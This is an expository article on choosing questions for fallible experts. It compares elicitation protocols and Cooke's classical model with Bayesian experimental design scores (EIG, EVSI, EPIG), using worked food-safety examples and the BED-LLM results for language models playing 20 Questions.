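# Choosing which questions to ask a fallible expert: Bayesian experimental design compared with random querying

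## Eliciting knowledge from experts who can be wrong

Expert elicitation means obtaining a person's knowledge in a form an analyst can use in a calculation, usually as probabilities. Analysts turn to it when a decision is due and the data are thin or missing. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists nuclear safety, food-borne disease, ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat among its applications. An expert's time is limited and some answers will be wrong, so the analyst has to choose which questions to ask. One way to choose is Bayesian experimental design, in which the analyst calculates how useful each possible question is likely to be before asking any, then asks the one likely to be most useful. This method is usually compared with picking questions at random.

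Suppose a food-safety analyst has twenty suppliers, each with a production line that is either contaminated or clean, and doesn't have time to test them all. A veteran inspector can answer five questions of the form "Is this supplier's line contaminated?", so the question budget is five.

From past records, the analyst estimates a 30 percent probability that supplier 7 has a contaminated line. This is the prior, the probability before the inspector answers. The inspector answers questions like this one correctly 80 percent of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no, so the inspector's reliability, r, is 0.8.

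Now the inspector says yes. Either the line is contaminated and the inspector got it right, which has probability 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24, or the line is clean and the inspector got it wrong, which has probability 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. Bayes' rule tells the analyst to keep only the possibilities that fit the answer and rescale them so that they add up to one:

$$P(\text{contaminated} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.24}{0.24 + 0.14} \approx 0.63$$

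The result is the posterior, the probability after the answer. If the inspector had said no, the same arithmetic would have given 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.56), or about 10 percent. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because a yes multiplies the odds of contamination by r/(1 − r), which is four here. When r = 0.5, this factor is one, so the analyst learns nothing from the answer.

Random querying picks the five suppliers to ask about by chance, ignoring what the analyst already knows. Suppose the analyst's prior is 30 percent for four of the twenty suppliers and 2 percent for the other sixteen. Five random questions will on average include just one of the four doubtful suppliers, and 28 percent of the time they will miss all four. The other questions will be about suppliers for whom the inspector's answer can hardly change the analyst's mind. At a prior of 2 percent, a yes raises the probability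 to about 7.5 percent and a no lowers it to 0.5 percent.

In this example, the analyst can do better than random querying without a theory. Choosing questions gets harder when several suppliers share a water source, so that an answer about one is also evidence about the others, or when the inspector knows some plants much better than others. The analyst then needs a score for each question. The standard score is expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty. Most practical work on elicitation, however, has concentrated on how to get good answers to questions already chosen.

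### How analysts usually question experts

In practice, experts are more often asked about quantities than asked yes-or-no questions. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reviews the methods that statisticians use to turn expert knowledge into prior distributions. Typically the analyst asks for a few summaries, such as percentiles, and then finds a probability distribution that matches them. The 5th percentile, for example, is a value that the expert thinks has a 5 percent chance of being higher than the truth. People will supply such numbers when asked, but their thinking about them may be very superficial.

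Psychologists have catalogued the ways experts go wrong. Mikkola and colleagues single out anchoring (staying too close to the first number mentioned), availability (judging by how easily examples come to mind), range-frequency effects (spreading probability too evenly over the questionnaire's categories) and overconfidence. Groups add another source of error, because people defer to a confident or eminent colleague. Four protocols dominate practice, and they differ mostly in how they handle the group.

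In the Delphi method, experts fill in a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator shows them what the others answered, and they answer again, usually for a few rounds. The original aim was consensus, but many users now stop before reaching it and combine the final answers with a formula. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with the most outspoken expert, but it also makes misunderstandings hard to clear up because the experts never talk. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, point out that answers can converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate, and that feedback seems to help most when it includes the reasons behind an opinion.

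The Sheffield framework, SHELF, combines experts' judgements through discussion. The experts first write down their judgements privately, which keeps them from anchoring on whoever speaks first. They then discuss their differences with a facilitator and settle on group judgements, to which the analyst fits a single distribution. Specialists call this behavioural aggregation, as opposed to mathematical aggregation, which combines judgements with a formula. Discussion lets experts pool what they know and discover when they have read a question differently. Hanea and colleagues are wary of the final consensus because groups that must agree are prone to groupthink and overconfidence, and because nobody can later reconstruct exactly how the group reached its figure.

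IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a compromise between the two. Each expert first answers alone, then sees the others' answers and debates them, then gives a second, anonymous estimate. The analyst combines the second estimates by a formula. For the probability of an event, the facilitator asks for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best estimate. This order is meant to keep experts from anchoring on their best estimate. For a quantity, the facilitator asks four questions instead of three.

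The developers of IDEA tested it in a forecasting tournament that a United States intelligence research agency began in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants answered questions about world events, and most of those who changed their forecasts after discussion moved them towards what later happened. No control group answered twice without discussion, so some of the gain may come from simply thinking again. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a natural-resource case study in which a group's pooled judgement almost always beat those of its individual members.

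### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

None of these three protocols requires the analyst to find out how good a particular expert is. The fourth, Roger Cooke's classical model, depends on it. The analyst asks each expert, usually individually, for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of every unknown quantity. Among the questions are some to which the analyst knows the answers, or will know them soon, and the expert does not. These are the seed questions, also called calibration questions. In a recent elicitation on food-borne illness, for instance, 48 experts had to say how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

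Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, write that a good seed question should come from the same field as the questions of interest and have the same format. The expert is not supposed to know the figure, because the analyst wants to see whether the expert can put sensible limits around it.

Two scores come out of the seed questions. The calibration score measures whether the expert's percentiles mean what they say, and it is the model's main defence against overconfidence. Three percentiles divide the range of possible values into four bins, and by the expert's own account the truth should land in these bins 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. With M seed questions, let $s_k$ be the share of true values that actually landed in bin k, and $p_k$ the share that should have. The analyst computes

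$$2M \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

which is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were accurate would do at least this badly by chance. Statisticians will recognise a p-value, which the analyst reads off a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

With ten seed questions, the best possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when one true value falls in the lowest bin, four in each of the middle bins and one in the highest. An expert whose counts are three, two, two and three scores about 0.002. Six of the ten true values fell outside this second expert's ranges, which were supposed to contain the truth nine times out of ten.

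The calibration score is a coarse measure. Hanea and Nane construct two experts who give the same answers, except that one gets four medians exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because a true value equal to the median counts towards the bin below it. They advise analysts to ignore differences of this size and worry only about very low scores, say below 0.05.

An expert could be well calibrated and still useless, by giving enormous ranges for everything. So there is also an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with a flat one over the whole plausible range. For one question it is

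$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{u_k}$$

where $u_k$ is the fraction of the plausible range that bin k covers. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 earn about 1.1, while 30, 50 and 70 earn 0.55. Doubling the width of the interval has roughly halved the score. The analyst averages over the seed questions to get one figure per expert.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, and it drops to zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Calibration mostly determines the differences in weight. According to Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, whereas calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. When the analyst sets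 the cutoff to maximise the combined score of the weighted average, often only one or two experts keep any weight.

For yes/no questions the measurement is simpler, since the share of seed questions that the expert gets right is a rough estimate of r. If the inspector gets 16 out of 20 right, the estimate is 0.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.58 to 0.92. This method also takes many questions. The classical model customarily uses ten seed questions, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least fifteen, all about things the analyst could have looked up. An analyst who can ask only five questions has to take r from the expert's past record or estimate it from the answers as they come in.

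### What 530 experts got right and wrong

Because seed questions have known answers, decades of classical-model studies have produced an unusually large record of how experts perform. Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 studies from 2006 onwards, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. About three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, low enough to reject their stated probabilities by the usual standard of statistical testing.

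The analysis compared three ways of getting a single best guess out of a panel. The benchmark was the plain average of the experts' medians, which is roughly what people do when they ask several experts for a number and take the mean. The first alternative was to average the experts' full distributions with equal weights and take the median of the result. The other was to do the same with performance weights. For each variable, Cooke and colleagues divided the benchmark's distance from the truth by the alternative's distance from the truth, and then took the geometric mean of these ratios over 570 variables. (They left out ten for which the performance-weighted median was exactly right, since the ratio would have been infinite.)

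The ratio was 1.46 for equal weights and 1.65 for performance weights, which the paper reports as improvements of 46 and 65 percent. At one point the paper describes the latter as a 65 percent "reduction in prediction error", but a ratio of 1.65 means that the error shrank to 1/1.65 of its former size, a reduction of about 39 percent. For equal weights the reduction is about 32 percent.

Dividing one ratio by the other shows that errors were about 1.13 times as large under equal weights as under performance weights. So most of the gain over the benchmark came from asking experts for distributions and pooling them, which requires no seed questions. The ground-beef question shows why pooling helps. The average of the 48 medians was 533, because a few very high guesses can raise an average a lot. The medians of both pooled distributions were close to the true figure of 200.

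The weighted combinations also had a small advantage in this comparison because Cooke and colleagues tested them on the same seed questions used to set the weights. The scores do not directly reward a median for being close to the truth, which reduces this advantage but does not eliminate it.

### Should better experts count for more?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether performance weights are worth the trouble, and a 2015 exchange in the journal *Risk Analysis* set out both positions. The critics argued that nobody has a reliable and valid measure of substantive expertise, that a handful of seed questions certainly does not provide one, and that unequal weights are therefore unlikely to bring any significant benefit. Equal weights are also easy to understand, need no defence, and spare experts from hearing that their opinion counted for nothing. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation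 of Expert Judgment* (2015) that the critics had not used the extensive performance data that was already publicly available.

Some of those data support Cooke. In a fairer test than the comparison above, Cooke and colleagues repeatedly set the weights using 80 percent of a study's seed questions and scored the result on the remaining 20 percent. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two schemes were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about twice in ten million tries.

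They also tested directly whether differences between experts are noise. If so, it should not matter who gave which answer, so they shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, a thousand times per study, and compared the real panel with the shuffled ones. By chance, the real panel's average calibration should have ranked in the top 5 percent of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the experts in a panel may be interchangeable in about one study in five.

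Other findings partly support the critics. On the held-out questions, performance weights had slightly worse calibration than equal weights (a mean score of 0.43 against 0.54), but they scored better overall because their distributions were narrower. The weights can also be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 ways of choosing the training questions, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from zero to one. In the forecasting tournament, Hanea and colleagues could calculate performance weights for only one group in one year, and the weights improved that group's forecasts by a small amount that was not statistically significant.

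The two sides also disagree about what would count as proof. Decision-makers care about the questions of interest, but the answers to those are seldom known in time to check the estimates, so nearly all the evidence comes from seed questions. Advocates of the classical model produced most of it. There is strong evidence that experts differ consistently across questions, but weaker evidence that weighting them differently produces much better estimates.

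In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) returned to the same 49 studies. They looked at where the true value fell in each expert's distribution, and measured how much of the variation came from the experts and how much from the questions. In the ice-sheet study, the questions explained 55 percent of the variation and the experts less than 2 percent. When a panel gets a quantity wrong, its members tend to get it wrong in the same direction. This is compatible with the shuffling result, since experts can share a misconception and still differ in how wide they set their ranges. But weighting the experts differently can't correct a mistake that the whole panel makes, and a single figure for an expert's reliability hides a good deal of variation between questions.

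### Treating an answer as data

The protocols so far mostly take the expert's statement at face value, or give it more or less weight. Mikkola and colleagues contrast two ways of interpreting the statement. In the older approach, which is still dominant, the analyst picks a convenient family of distributions and finds the member that best fits the expert's numbers. If the numbers are inconsistent with one another, the analyst accepts the best compromise, without a particular theory of how the inconsistency arose.

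The alternative goes back to the 1970s and has the name supra-Bayesian. Here the analyst treats the expert's statement as an observation, much like a reading from an imperfect instrument. The analyst starts with a prior of their own, p(θ), over the unknown θ. They also need a response model, p(z | q, θ), which gives the probability that the expert will answer z to question q if θ is the true state of affairs. (Mikkola and colleagues call it a user model.) After questions $q_1$ to $q_n$ and answers $z_1$ to $z_n$, and if the expert's errors on different questions are independent, Bayes' rule gives

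$$p(\theta \mid \text{answers}) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid q_i, \theta)$$

The inspector with r = 0.8 was an example of this. The only assumption in that response model was that the inspector answers correctly with probability 0.8.

Mikkola and colleagues want to recover what the expert believes, so their θ is the state of affairs the expert takes to be true, and their response model covers errors in expressing that belief. The food-safety analyst wants to know about the production lines. The algebra is identical, but the analyst's response model also has to allow for the belief itself being wrong.

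A response model can be as detailed as the analyst's knowledge of the expert allows. Suppose the inspector has lived through a bad outbreak and is now overly cautious, saying yes for 90 percent of contaminated lines but also for 40 percent of clean ones. A yes about supplier 7 then raises the probability only from 30 to 49 percent, because this inspector says yes so readily. A no lowers it to about 7 percent, further than before. The analyst can use seed questions to estimate the numbers in the response model.

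The response model is also what makes it possible to choose questions. To compare questions before asking them, the analyst has to know what answers to expect and what each would do to the probabilities. Averaging the response model over the prior supplies the first:

$$p(z \mid q) = \int p(z \mid q, \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

For supplier 7 and the original inspector, the chance of a yes is 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38. The analyst therefore knows before asking that the question has a 38 percent chance of raising the probability from 30 to 63 percent and a 62 percent chance of lowering it to 10 percent. For a supplier at 2 percent, the chance of a yes is 21 percent, nearly all of it from false alarms, and neither answer would change the probability much. The analyst can make the same forecast for all twenty suppliers and rank them. An analyst who only fits a curve to the expert's numbers can't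 make this forecast, because the method doesn't model how the expert would answer a new question.

Mikkola and colleagues call the resulting procedure active elicitation. Each answer helps determine the next question, and they present the procedure as a way to make the most of limited expert effort. Only a minority of researchers were pursuing it when they wrote. They also found very few studies comparing elicitation methods of any kind, and no standard tests for doing so.

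The established protocols leave little room for it, because their questions are fixed in advance. Hanea and Nane have the analyst write the questions before the elicitation begins and try them out on one or two specialists, who look for ambiguous wording and estimate how long the session will take. In Delphi and IDEA the second round repeats the questions of the first. There are good reasons for this. A badly worded question wastes everyone's time, and an analyst can compare experts fairly only if they have all answered the same seed questions. (Cooke and colleagues had to drop four of the 530 experts from their shuffling test because they had skipped some.)

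With a fixed questionnaire, the analyst cannot change the questions in response to the expert's answers. If the inspector's first answer nearly settles the matter for every supplier on the same water source, the analyst must still ask about each of them. To keep the careful wording but allow for such changes, an analyst can prepare and test a long list of questions beforehand, then choose which to ask, and in what order, during the session.

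## Scoring a question by expected information gain

To score the questions on a prepared list by expected information gain, the analyst needs a measure of uncertainty. The standard one is entropy. If θ can take several values with probabilities p(θ), its entropy in bits is

$$H[p(\theta)] = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$$

A fact with even odds has one bit of entropy, a set of four equally likely explanations has two, and a certainty has none. Supplier 7, with a 30 percent chance of contamination, has 0.88 bits, while a supplier with a 2 percent chance has 0.14.

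Lindley proposed in 1956 that the worth of an experiment is the entropy it should remove, taking the measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For a question q with possible answers z, the expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H[p(\theta)] - \sum_{z} p(z \mid q)\, H[p(\theta \mid z, q)]$$

Before the inspector answers, the entropy for supplier 7 is 0.881 bits. A no would lower the probability of contamination to about 10 percent and the entropy to 0.459 bits. A yes would raise the probability to 63 percent, which is closer to even odds, so the entropy would rise to 0.949 bits. Weighting these entropies by the chances of a no and a yes (0.62 and 0.38) gives an average of 0.645 bits, so the EIG is 0.881 − 0.645 = 0.236 bits. A single answer can leave the analyst less certain, but the average entropy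 after an answer is never higher than the entropy before it. For a supplier at 2 percent, the EIG is 0.023 bits, about a tenth as much.

### The same score from the answer's side

There is another way to write the EIG, and most software uses it. Both entropies in the definition are averages of logarithms, so they combine into one average over pairs of a state θ and an answer z, where θ comes from the prior and z from the response model:

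$$\text{EIG}(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid z, q)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is the prior times p(z | q, θ) / p(z | q). Dividing by the prior leaves only that last ratio:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(z \mid q, \theta)}{p(z \mid q)}\right] = H[p(z \mid q)] - \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\, H[p(z \mid q, \theta)]$$

The only extra assumption is that choosing a question does not by itself change the prior. The expected information gain is the mutual information between the answer and the truth. Because mutual information is symmetric, it also measures how much learning the truth would reduce uncertainty about the answer, on average.

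The first term is the entropy of the predicted answer, which measures how unsure the analyst is of what the expert will say. The second term, which is subtracted, measures how unsure the analyst would still be of the answer, on average, after learning the truth. This remaining uncertainty comes from the expert's errors or from a vague question, and asking more questions cannot turn it into knowledge about θ. For supplier 7, the chance of a yes is 38 percent, which has an entropy of 0.958 bits. If the analyst knew the state of the line, the answer would still be wrong 20 percent of the time, which has an entropy of 0.722 bits. The difference is again 0.236 bits.

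Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, explained why this version is easier to compute. It uses the entropy of the answer, which has only two possible values for a yes/no question, instead of the entropy of θ. Twenty production lines can be clean or contaminated in about a million combinations, and if θ is continuous its entropy may be intractable. The original definition also requires a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question, which is 40 updates for 20 yes/no questions, whereas the rearranged one needs only the current posterior. Houlsby and colleagues called this method Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), because the best question is one for which the hypotheses confidently predict different answers.

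### Four explanations and two questions

Suppose meat from supplier 7 has made people ill, and an analyst considers four sources equally likely: the well, the ice machine, the slicer and the cold store. The analyst has time to ask an inspector one of two questions. Question A is "Was it the well?" The inspector knows the local wells and would answer correctly 90 percent of the time. Question B is "Did the contamination happen before slicing?" The correct answer is yes if the source was the well or the ice machine. The inspector would answer this question correctly only 70 percent of the time.

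| | A: the well? | B: before slicing? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes if it was the well | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Chance of yes if it was the ice machine | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Chance of yes if it was the slicer | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Chance of yes if it was the cold store | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Overall chance of yes | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the answer | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| Average entropy given the truth | 0.469 | 0.881 |
| EIG in bits | 0.412 | 0.119 |

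Question A's expected information gain is more than three times question B's. A rule that scored questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would still choose B, because B splits the explanations evenly and its two answers are equally likely. But most of that unpredictability comes from the inspector's errors.

The original definition gives the same figure. A yes to question A would give the well a probability of 75 percent and each of the others 8.3 percent, with an entropy of 1.21 bits. A no would give the well 3.6 percent and each of the others 32.1 percent, with an entropy of 1.75 bits. The average entropy, weighted by the probabilities of a yes (0.3) and a no (0.7), is 1.59 bits, which is 0.41 below the starting value of two.

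### The full loop

To use the score over a whole session, the analyst repeats the following steps.

1. Take the current posterior over θ. At the start this is the prior.
2. List the candidate questions.
3. For each candidate, simulate the answers: use the response model to find what the expert might say and how likely each answer is.
4. Compute each candidate's EIG.
5. Ask the question with the highest score.
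6. Update the posterior with the actual answer, and either stop or go back to the first step.

The ranking can change after a single answer. If the inspector says no to question A, the EIG of question B becomes 0.109 bits. Asking question A again would yield at most 0.085 bits, even if the inspector's second judgement were independent of the first.

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) write in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that choosing questions one by one in this way usually works better than choosing them all at the start. They warn that the analyst should also update any quantities that the model needs but that are not of interest in themselves, such as how strongly a shared water source links the suppliers. Otherwise, later choices will ignore part of what the earlier answers revealed.

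### Computing the score

When θ has too many values to list, the analyst draws a sample of N states, θ₁ to θ_N, from the current posterior. If there are only a few possible answers, a simple sum is enough. Average the response model over the sample to get the predicted answer probabilities,

$$\hat{p}(z \mid q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(z \mid q, \theta_n)$$

and then

$$\text{EIG}(q) \approx H[\hat{p}(z \mid q)] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H[p(z \mid q, \theta_n)]$$

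The sum over answers is exact, so the only error comes from sampling the states. For a yes/no question, the calculation takes N evaluations of the response model.

An expert who gives a number, or three percentiles, has far too many possible answers to list. The analyst then has to sample the answers as well, and the standard tool is nested Monte Carlo. Draw a state θ_n from the posterior and simulate an answer z_n to go with it. Then draw M further states, θ′₁ to θ′_M, and work out how probable that answer is on average across them. The estimate is

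$$\text{EIG}(q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{p(z_n \mid q, \theta_n)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(z_n \mid q, \theta'_m)}$$

This estimator is slow, because the computation grows with N times M, and it is also biased. The logarithm of a noisy average is on average too low, and the estimator subtracts that logarithm, so its result is on average too high for any finite M. Even with the best balance between N and M, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computation, compared with four times for ordinary Monte Carlo. Rainforth and colleagues describe newer estimators that match the rate of ordinary Monte Carlo. Some fit an approximation to p(z | q) once and reuse it for every simulated answer, and others cancel the bias by combining estimates with different values of M. Yes/no and multiple-choice questions don't require any of these estimators.

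### Looking further ahead, asking in batches and stopping

The loop is greedy, meaning it picks the best next question as if that question were the last. This can go wrong when two answers are useful only together. Suppose the inspector remembers the colour of a tag on a production line and which colour meant "contaminated" that year, while the analyst knows neither. With both answers, the analyst would know whether the line was contaminated, but either answer alone gives no information about that, so each question has an EIG of zero.

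The ideal plan for the whole session maximises the total EIG, which is the sum of the expected gains at each step. Finding it by brute force is practical only for very small problems. With 20 yes/no questions and a budget of five, there are about 60 million sequences of questions and answers. Houlsby and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, but that theory shows greedy choice can come close to the best plan.

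Another option is to do the planning beforehand. Deep adaptive design trains a neural network on simulated sessions to choose the next question directly from the answers so far. Rainforth and colleagues report that such networks choose almost instantly and have gathered more information than greedy choice, partly because they learn to plan and partly because they avoid the errors of approximate updating during the session. Training takes a lot of computing, so it makes most sense when the same kind of session will happen many times.

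An expert who fills in a form answers a batch of questions at once, so the analyst has to choose them as a set. Adding up their individual scores can favor the wrong set because it counts overlapping information more than once. Suppose two suppliers share a well, so that both are contaminated or both are clean, with even odds. If the inspector is right 80 percent of the time, a question about either supplier is worth 0.278 bits. Questions about both add up to 0.556 bits, but because the answers overlap, the pair is worth only 0.461, even if the inspector's errors are independent. Asking about one of them and about supplier 7 is better, at 0.514 bits. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) traces the same problem to a common approximation of the EIG that adds up across questions.

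Scoring every set of questions jointly takes a lot of computation, since there are 15,504 ways to choose five questions from 20 and each set has 32 patterns of answers. The analyst can instead build the set greedily, adding at each step the question that most increases the joint score. Under the analyst's model, the best adaptive plan is at least as good as the best fixed form, because a fixed form is an adaptive plan that ignores the answers.

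The session often ends when the budget runs out, or when entropy or the best remaining EIG falls below a threshold. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, object that a fixed threshold is short-sighted because it ignores what later questions could reveal. In the example of the coloured tags, a threshold on EIG would end the session before the first question. Cheng and Huan prove that, for a given way of choosing questions, the analyst should stop exactly when stopping now is worth at least as much as the expected value of continuing, counting every later question and its cost.

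The simplest example is an unknown number that the analyst measures repeatedly with some noise. Four measurements provide 2.20, 0.34, 0.20 and 0.14 nats of information in turn (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If measurements cost nothing, it is best to use all four. At a cost of 0.25 per measurement the best number is two, and at 0.5 it is one. The analyst can work out the stopping point in advance here because the remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the measured values.

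Harder problems need a learned rule, but training can produce one that stops collecting data too early. Cheng and Huan trained a program to steer a mobile sensor towards a source of pollution. With ordinary training, the program underestimated the value of later measurements, so it stopped early and never collected the data that would have corrected the estimate. It settled on about 2.4 measurements per search. When Cheng and Huan made it complete long searches early in training, it settled on slightly more than three and received a substantially higher reward.

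### When information is the wrong goal

These stopping rules put a price on information, and that is awkward, because few analysts could say what a bit is worth to them. Lindley intended his measure for cases where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The food-safety analyst does have a decision to make. For this there is an older kind of score, the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa popularised in the 1960s. If U(a, θ) is the utility of taking action a when the truth is θ, then

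$$\text{EVSI}(q) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid q)\, \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta) \mid z, q] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,\theta)]$$

A question's value is how much better the analyst expects to do by choosing after hearing the answer instead of before, so it is zero if no possible answer would change the choice.

EVSI and EIG can rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose stopping a production line costs 10,000 dollars and leaving a contaminated one running costs 200,000. The analyst then does best to stop any line with more than a 5 percent chance of contamination. Supplier 7 is at 30 percent, and a no would lower that only to about 10 percent, so the analyst will stop the line whatever the inspector says. The question therefore has an EVSI of zero, despite its EIG of 0.236 bits. For a supplier at 2 percent, a yes would raise the probability to 7.5 percent and lead the analyst to stop the line. Asking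 about this supplier reduces the expected loss from 4,000 dollars to 2,920, so the question's EVSI is 1,080 dollars, although its EIG is only 0.023 bits.

Analysts use EIG partly because EVSI needs a utility function. Houlsby and colleagues point out that the analyst may not know this function in advance, or may want the answers to serve several decisions. EVSI can also take a great deal of computation, and it works badly with greedy selection. If a second, equally reliable inspector could independently judge supplier 7, two noes would lower the probability to 2.6 percent and the line would not have to stop. The two answers together are worth 2,200 dollars, but either alone is worth nothing, so a greedy analyst using EVSI would never ask for the first. Under EIG, an answer can score for progress towards a decision even if it doesn't settle the decision.

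Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, found no universal agreement on what counts as a valid measure of information, and set out minimum requirements for one. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, argued that measures based on utility and measures based on probability alone are less distinct than they seem. Expected information gain (EIG) is the special case of the expected value of sample information (EVSI) in which the analyst's task is to report probabilities and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. But EVSI is the better guide when the decision is close and its consequences are known.

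EIG can also mislead when θ is the wrong target. Analysts often score questions by what the answers would reveal about a model's parameters, when they only want the model for its predictions. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, give an example with a model of an unknown curve, in which nearby points have similar heights and distant points are almost unrelated. The analyst wants to predict the curve between 0 and 1 but measures it at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information gained about the whole curve goes to infinity, because the measured points are far apart and each reveals something new, but the information gained about the curve between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

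Their remedy is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). Let x* be a case drawn at random from those the analyst will have to judge, and y* its outcome. Then

$$\text{EPIG}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x^*}\Big[ H[p(y^* \mid x^*)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\, H[p(y^* \mid x^*, z, q)] \Big]$$

This is still an EIG, with the predictions in place of θ. *When, Where, How* (2026), which applies the idea to models that predict from tabular data, notes that for a given target case the gain is zero exactly when no possible answer would change the prediction. The food-safety analyst might learn a lot about a general model of contamination by asking about an unusual plant that closed years ago, but the question's EPIG would be close to zero if no current supplier resembles that plant.

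Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the two scores with random querying on an artificial problem with two classes. They ran the test 100 times, each time obtaining the classes of 50 points from a pool of 100,000. Choosing points by information about the parameters did much worse than choosing at random. It repeatedly selected unusual points at the edges, and a larger pool made this worse because it contained more of them. EPIG did not have this problem. In another test, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG did much better than the parameter score, and it still performed well without advance information about which images would have to be classified. On three standard datasets, EPIG matched or beat the parameter score.

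Random querying can outperform Bayesian experimental design when the score rewards the wrong thing or when the model is wrong. Rainforth and colleagues illustrate the second case with fitting a straight line, where the most informative measurements are always at the two extremes. If the true relationship is curved, an analyst who measures only the extremes will never detect the curve. Random questions would eventually include the middle.

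### BED-LLM: letting a language model write the questions

Everything so far assumes that the analyst has a list of questions and a response model. The analyst can write both by hand for twenty suppliers but not for an open-ended conversation. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) get both from a large language model. They test the method mainly on 20 Questions, a game in which a player tries to identify something by asking yes/no questions.

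At each turn, the language model generates at least 15 varied guesses that fit the answers so far. The program discards any guess for which the language model gives an earlier answer a probability below 0.2, and treats the remaining guesses as equally likely. The language model then generates 15 questions and estimates the probability of each possible answer for every pair of question and guess. The program uses these probabilities in the exact sum given earlier to calculate each question's EIG, and asks the question with the highest EIG.

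Choudhury and colleagues explain the scoring with illustrative values for a game in which the answers so far show that the target is a man born in the 20th century.

| Candidate question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy given the person | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
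| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the question about metal is nearly as unpredictable as the answer to the one about Europe. But knowing who the person is would hardly help to predict it, so asking the question would do little to identify them.

The main test used six language models and three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and things. A second copy of the language model knew the target and answered the questions. The paper reports an average gain in success rate of 37.4 percentage points over just prompting the model to ask good questions, though the 18 combinations of model and target set in its results table average 40. The gain was largest for Mistral-Large on celebrities, where success rose from 19 to 91 percent, and smallest for Llama-3.1-8B on things, where it rose from 10 to 26 percent.

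Choudhury and colleagues also ran versions of the method with one part changed, which help show where the gain comes from. These are the averages over the same 18 combinations.

| How the program chose its questions | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 30% |
| Prompting with written reasoning before each question | 40% |
| Language model picks from the candidate questions by its own judgement | 39% |
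| Most even split of the guesses | 55% |
| Highest entropy of the answer | 58% |
| Highest EIG | 71% |
| Highest EIG, but without discarding guesses that contradict earlier answers | 27% |

Subtracting the unpredictability in the answer that would remain even if the target were known adds 13 points, using probabilities the program already has. Keeping the guesses consistent with earlier answers matters even more, because an accurate score is of little use if the probabilities that go into it are wrong. Without a consistency check, language models kept suggesting targets that earlier answers had ruled out. In one game, GPT-4o-mini proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after learning that the target was male.

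In a second test, the program asked five multiple-choice questions about a user's taste in films and then recommended ten films. A language model played each of 200 users, following profiles based on real ratings, and rated the recommendations. BED-LLM again did better than direct prompting and than choosing questions by answer entropy, but by a smaller margin. Its advantage was clearest when one language model asked the questions and a different one answered them.

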